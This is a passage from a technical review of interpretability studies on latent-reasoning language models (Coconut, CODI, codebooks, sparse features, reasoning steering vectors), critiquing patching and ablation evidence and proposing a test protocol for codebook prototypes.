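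Patching part of a model's state can change the output more than patching the whole state if the rest would counteract the change. Training that rewards large effects tends to select such parts. The best-known method trained this way is distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to patch. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, it typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than to maximize the effect. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess in the state just before the output.

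Codebooks avoid some of these problems. With hard selection and one active prototype, swapping one prototype for another inserts a vector that the later layers received in training. But the average of two prototypes may be a vector they never received, and even a swapped-in prototype can form a combination with the rest of the hidden state that did not occur in training. A researcher who trains a new vector to bring out a prototype's supposed strategy also faces the problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, so she should compare the vector's effect with the effect of copying the whole state.

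### Latent vectors that a model can do without

Coconut and CODI are two common methods for continuous latent reasoning. In both, the model feeds its final hidden state at one position back in as the input at the next, instead of choosing a word. CODI first passes the state through a small extra network. After a fixed number of these latent vectors, often six, the model writes its answer.

The model produces these vectors after the question and can use them to answer it, as some codebook models can with their prototypes. In both cases, the model also sees the question directly. Making the vectors discrete limits their values but doesn't force the model to use them.

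In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five vectors. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic puzzles about made-up categories, the models rarely needed any latent vectors to reach their usual answer, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. The latent models did need some of their vectors on GSM8k-Aug, a large set of school arithmetic problems.

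The apparent benefit of latent reasoning on the puzzles evidently came from differences in training. On ProsQA, the Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a version trained to answer immediately, but only the Coconut version had seen worked solutions during training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained each model to answer immediately, reason in words and reason in latent vectors. With the same training, immediate answers were exactly as accurate as Coconut's latent reasoning on both puzzle sets and within 0.4 points of CODI's.

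The arithmetic results of these three-mode models are less consistent. Latent reasoning beat immediate answers by 5.9 points in one of the four models, but in the other three the difference ranged from 0.9 points in favour of latent reasoning to 2.4 points against it. So a model can depend on its latents once it has started using them, even if the same training would let it do nearly as well by answering immediately. Removing the latents measures that dependence, but it doesn't show whether the problem required latent reasoning.

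Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to decode the reasoning on the arithmetic problems. They scored each latent vector against the model's vocabulary, kept the ten best-matching tokens, and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known correct solution. If they allowed numbers from the question as inputs to each step, they found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. They found solutions taken from other problems in only 2% to 8% of cases. This is a weak baseline, because those solutions use numbers that the question often doesn't contain.

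They next changed one number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as arithmetic would predict. For 67% of the correct answers from the Coconut version of GPT-2, they could assemble a complete solution in which every step passed three such checks. This shows that the vectors track the calculation closely. However, the test still only shows what can be decoded from the vectors, because the researchers changed the question and not the vectors themselves. They explicitly don't claim that the model uses these traces.

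*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found a similar division between tasks by corrupting the question and then restoring the clean states at selected positions. Restoring the latent positions recovered almost none of the original behaviour on graph puzzles. On arithmetic, though, restoring all of them together recovered more of it in several models than restoring any other set of positions.

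Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, drew a much more negative conclusion from Coconut versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They swapped the five latent vectors between different questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, and in two models it rose slightly. Swapping written reasoning in the same way lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points.

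However, the latent swap changed 8% to 23% of the answers, so the vectors had some influence, though gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, since a written chain often states or strongly suggests an answer. And the researchers had trained the models on PrOntoQA, one of the puzzle sets for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latents unnecessary. Latents learned on puzzles about made-up categories are of little use for an exam question on law or chemistry.

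Zhang and colleagues also shifted the latents along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This changed the model's response as intended in 0% to 10% of cases, compared with 12% to 58% when they shifted the states behind written reasoning. That test measures whether information about harmfulness passes through the latents, but it provides little evidence about whether intermediate steps do.

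### Causal effects on arithmetic

The clearest positive result comes from earlier work that Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on, in which researchers patched a CODI model on three-step problems like the one about the choir. The third of the model's six latent vectors holds the first intermediate result, and the fifth holds the second. The researchers replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate result and fell noticeably when they had a different one. When the researchers gave the fifth vector a different value, the model produced the answer implied by that value much more often than after a random replacement.

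This passes the replacement test, but the effect was limited. The original answer was still the correct one for the question, and the model often gave it. In another experiment, the researchers obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal states over many versions of the problem, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring latents with the right intermediate results raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model.

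In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) patched states at the question, latent and answer positions of CODI models on a task with only one valid chain of steps. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the model stored intermediate results when there were fewer than three steps but lost the middle ones in longer chains. It computed the last step at the answer position. A test that edited only the final latent vectors could therefore easily miss the calculation.

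Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied latent reasoning in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on arithmetic. They conclude that the latents are faithful, transferable encodings of the reasoning and that the early ones are critical to the answer, but their intervention results are weaker than these conclusions suggest.

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
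|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early vector towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector along the gradient | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant all latents from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Removing every latent vector left about nine answers in ten unchanged and lowered the probability of the target answer by only about 14% on average (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). The transplants, which come closest to a replacement test, changed one answer in 40. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they transfer a reasoning plan. The paper cites a directional score of 48.3% as support for that claim. If this is the share of transplants that made the donor's answer more likely, it is about the rate expected by chance.

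The gradient edit changed more than twice as many answers as removing everything. But it moves a vector in whichever direction most increases the probability of a chosen answer, so it shows that the output is sensitive to that position. The model may not make such a change on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a similar concern about learned directions.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in the tasks and tests. Arithmetic produces intermediate numbers worth storing, whereas a model can often solve the category puzzles as it reads the question. Larger models may also do more of the arithmetic before the first latent vector, which could explain why removal had so little effect in the study by Chang, Bai and colleagues. Replacement works best when the researcher knows which vector holds which number, as in the CODI experiment. Such a replacement changes a number in the calculation,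 for example from 14 to 10, but leaves the strategy the same.

### A codebook that the answers bypass

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested a discrete system, DLR-SFT, which generates codes from a finite codebook. They compared it with RoT, a model with continuous latents learned from images of written solutions. DLR-SFT follows the same general approach as Chang, Liu and colleagues, who train a decoder to turn prototypes back into text. In each model, Wei and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the latents.

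| Latents given to the model | Accuracy of RoT (continuous) | Accuracy of DLR-SFT (discrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| From another problem | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| The same constant for every problem | 0.43 | about 0.53 |
| Random, with matching length | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Deleting RoT's latents cuts its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but any set of real latents works. They seem to signal that the model should now answer, and the decoder could recover no reasoning from them. A researcher who had only deleted the latents might have credited them with the reasoning.

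The discrete model fails in the opposite way. A decoder can recover intermediate reasoning from its codes, but the model's answers hardly depend on the codes. When the researchers hid the question from the part of the model that produces the answer but left the codes in place, accuracy fell to 0.01.

This is only one discrete system, and Wei and colleagues present it to motivate their own method. Its name suggests that it was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the reinforcement learning that Chang, Liu and colleagues add might make the answers depend more on the codes. Still, it shows that a codebook can be decodable without affecting the answer. Wei and colleagues attribute both failures to training. If the model is always given the question, it can predict the answer well without using the latents, and adding a separate objective that makes the latents decodable doesn't change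 this. Their own method requires a separate reader to produce the answer from the latents without being given the question.

### Sparse features inside the reasoning loop

Another way to make a model use readable units is to put them in its only path from one latent step to the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, do something close to this with a system called LSTR. It computes each latent vector from the current hidden state h as

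$$\hat z_{t+1} = W_{\text{skip}}\,h_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,s_t + b .$$

The first term, the skip path, is a linear map. In the second term, s holds the activations of 32,768 learned features, and only the 128 strongest stay active. Each vector stands for a short block of words in a written solution, and training moves it towards the combined embeddings of those words. The model uses the vector as its next input, so deleting a feature changes the next step.

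With two words per latent vector, LSTR solved 40.2% of GSM8k-Aug. CoLaR, a similar method without sparse features, solved 40.1%, and written reasoning solved 49.4%. The sparse features therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, compared with other latent reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues then deleted the most active features at every step. For comparison, they also deleted random active features and, in CoLaR, the largest dimensions of the latents. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

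| Units deleted per step | LSTR, most active | LSTR, random active | CoLaR, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| 3 | −11.8 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 5 | −15.1 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| 10 | −16.5 | −0.7 | −3.0 |

The most active features clearly matter to the output, but the researchers also found that switching off the whole sparse path, with all 128 features, lowered accuracy by only 5 points, to 35.2%. Removing ten features lowered it by more than three times as much.

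The features may partly cancel each other. Suppose a latent vector needs a correction of +3 in some direction, and the ten strongest features supply +10 while the other 118 supply −7. Deleting all 128 leaves an error of 3, but deleting only the ten leaves an error of 10. A separate training term also trains the skip path to predict the next latent vector on its own, so its output is a reasonable substitute when the sparse path is off. The 16.5 points may therefore reflect a distorted latent vector more than the loss of what those ten features contribute.

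The random control doesn't rule this out, because randomly chosen features have smaller activations and deleting them changes the vector less. A fairer control would delete weaker features until the vector had moved the same distance. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses a matched control of this kind when it patches written reasoning, by also patching an equal number of random positions elsewhere in the text.

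The skip path gives another reason to be careful when interpreting removal tests. Switching it off in the finished model reduced accuracy to 0.3%, but a model trained without it from the beginning reached 35.3%. So the finished model can't work without the path, even though the task hardly requires it.

LSTR's features don't yet have established meanings. The researchers label each feature by finding the word embeddings it points towards, a method they call a weak semantic probe, and leave systematic labelling to future work. In one case they show, editing an early feature changes the later steps and the answer. To connect a feature to an operation, they would have to replace, say, a feature for addition with one for subtraction and get the corresponding answer, and even that would identify an operation rather than a strategy.

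### Reasoning behaviours as steering vectors

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) derived categories of behaviour from a model that reasons at length, then tested whether those categories could make a simpler model reason. They studied nine pairs, each with a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it.

For each thinking model, the researchers averaged the hidden states within each sentence of its written reasoning and trained an SAE on the averages. The final SAEs have only 5 to 15 features, and assigning a sentence to its strongest feature works much like selecting a prototype. A language model then named each feature from example sentences. For one thinking model, 14 of 15 names matched labels that people had written. The features were also stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE from five random starts,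 93.3% of features on average had a close match in another run, compared with roughly 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

The features describe variation in the thinking model and may not be directions that affect the base model. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a new steering vector for each category. They passed the thinking model's text through the base model and found the positions where the two models would choose different next tokens. At each of these positions, they took the category with the strongest SAE activation and trained its vector, along with a small network that sets the vector's strength, to make the base model predict the thinking model's token.

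In the final test, the base model writes the solution while the thinking model follows along. If they agree on the next token, the base model writes it. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the thinking model's hidden state, and the matching vector steers the base model. The researchers measure how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid recovers:

$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}} .$$

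For four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base model's score and the thinking model's on three mathematics test sets, with steering at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the average was 11%. If a base model scored 50% and a thinking model 80%, for example, a hybrid that recovered 76% of the gap would score 72.8%.

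Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The few vectors recover an impressive amount, but the hybrid also gets information from the thinking model at every token. Each disagreement between the two models shows where the base model was about to depart from a better solver's path, and knowing where to intervene could help whichever category the SAE picked. Running the hybrid with shuffled categories, or with a single vector for all of them, would measure how much the categories themselves contribute.

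The accuracy of the vectors' names also needs a separate test. The vectors are trained to predict the right next token, so one named "checking a result" could succeed just by making certain words more likely. An analyst could apply it at random points in new solutions and count how often the base model checks a result. The vectors' effect may depend on the training text too. A model that imitates another's reasoning also picks up its phrasing, which a few vectors may be unable to reproduce, so the 11% could partly reflect style.

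These categories are closer to reasoning than the topics Tamkin and colleagues used to steer their codebook models. They are still smaller than strategies, because Venhoff and colleagues define a reasoning mechanism as a single operation, such as verifying a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

### A protocol for a codebook

The same tools can test whether a codebook's prototypes work as strategies. The researcher needs problems that the model can solve by at least two strategies, a way to identify the strategy in each solution, and prototypes that she has already linked to strategies on other problems. She then makes four changes, one at a time:

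1. She deletes the prototype that the model selected, and in a separate run deletes everything the codebook contributes.
2. She swaps the prototype for one linked to another strategy.
3. She shuffles the codebook, so that selecting one prototype inserts the vector of another.
4. She replaces the inserted vectors with their average over many problems.

| Change | If prototypes are strategies | If they are a generic prompt | If they are unused |
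|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The model uses that strategy less often or carries it out badly; other strategies are unaffected | Deleting one does little; deleting all lowers accuracy on every kind of problem | No change |
| Swap | The model switches to the other strategy and still gets the right answer where that strategy applies | Little change | No change |
| Shuffle | The strategy follows the inserted vector, and accuracy falls where it doesn't suit the problem | Little change | No change |
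| Average | The choice of strategy no longer depends on the prototype; accuracy falls where only one strategy works | Little change | No change |

Deleting all the prototypes shows whether the model uses the codebook at all. If it does, swapping prototypes can show whether the codebook works as a set of strategies or only as a generic prompt. The LC-FT ablation was a deletion, so it could not tell strategies from a generic prompt. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, RoT's codebook behaved like a generic prompt, and DLR-SFT's was close to unused.

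The researcher has to let the model compute the weights or select a prototype before she shuffles the vectors, and then keep those weights or that selection fixed. In the formula for LC-FT, the codebook C determines both the weights and the vectors being blended, so if she reorders its rows earlier, the weights are reordered in the same way and the blend is unchanged. Likewise, a model that selects the nearest prototype would still select the same vector. In models that write prototypes as tokens, she can exchange the tokens' input vectors instead.

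Each swap needs a control of the same kind. For a set of problems that the model normally solves with a running total, she can compute

$$P(\text{pairing} \mid \text{pairing prototype inserted}) - P(\text{pairing} \mid \text{other running-total prototype inserted}).$$

If the model pairs terms in 62 of 100 problems after the first kind of swap and in 7 after the second, the effect is 55 percentage points. Subtracting the second rate, which is the control, removes any effect of simply disturbing the model. She should also copy the whole hidden state from a run that used pairing. If the prototype alone causes many more switches than the whole state does, the extra switches may not reflect anything the model does on its own.

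Prototypes could also hold intermediate results, as CODI's latent vectors do. A researcher can test this by swapping prototypes between two problems that use the same strategy but different numbers. If the answer moves towards the one implied by the other problem's numbers, the prototype contains part of the calculation.

The average is the least reliable of the four changes, because it may be a vector that the model never receives. If it lowers accuracy, she should repeat the test with a single real prototype inserted for every problem. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is easier to interpret. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that, for each of four visual reasoning models, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy about the same, and points out that one such replacement is enough to show that the original latents weren't necessary for that accuracy.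 For a codebook, she should also check that the mix of strategies stayed the same, since a model can switch strategies without its accuracy changing.
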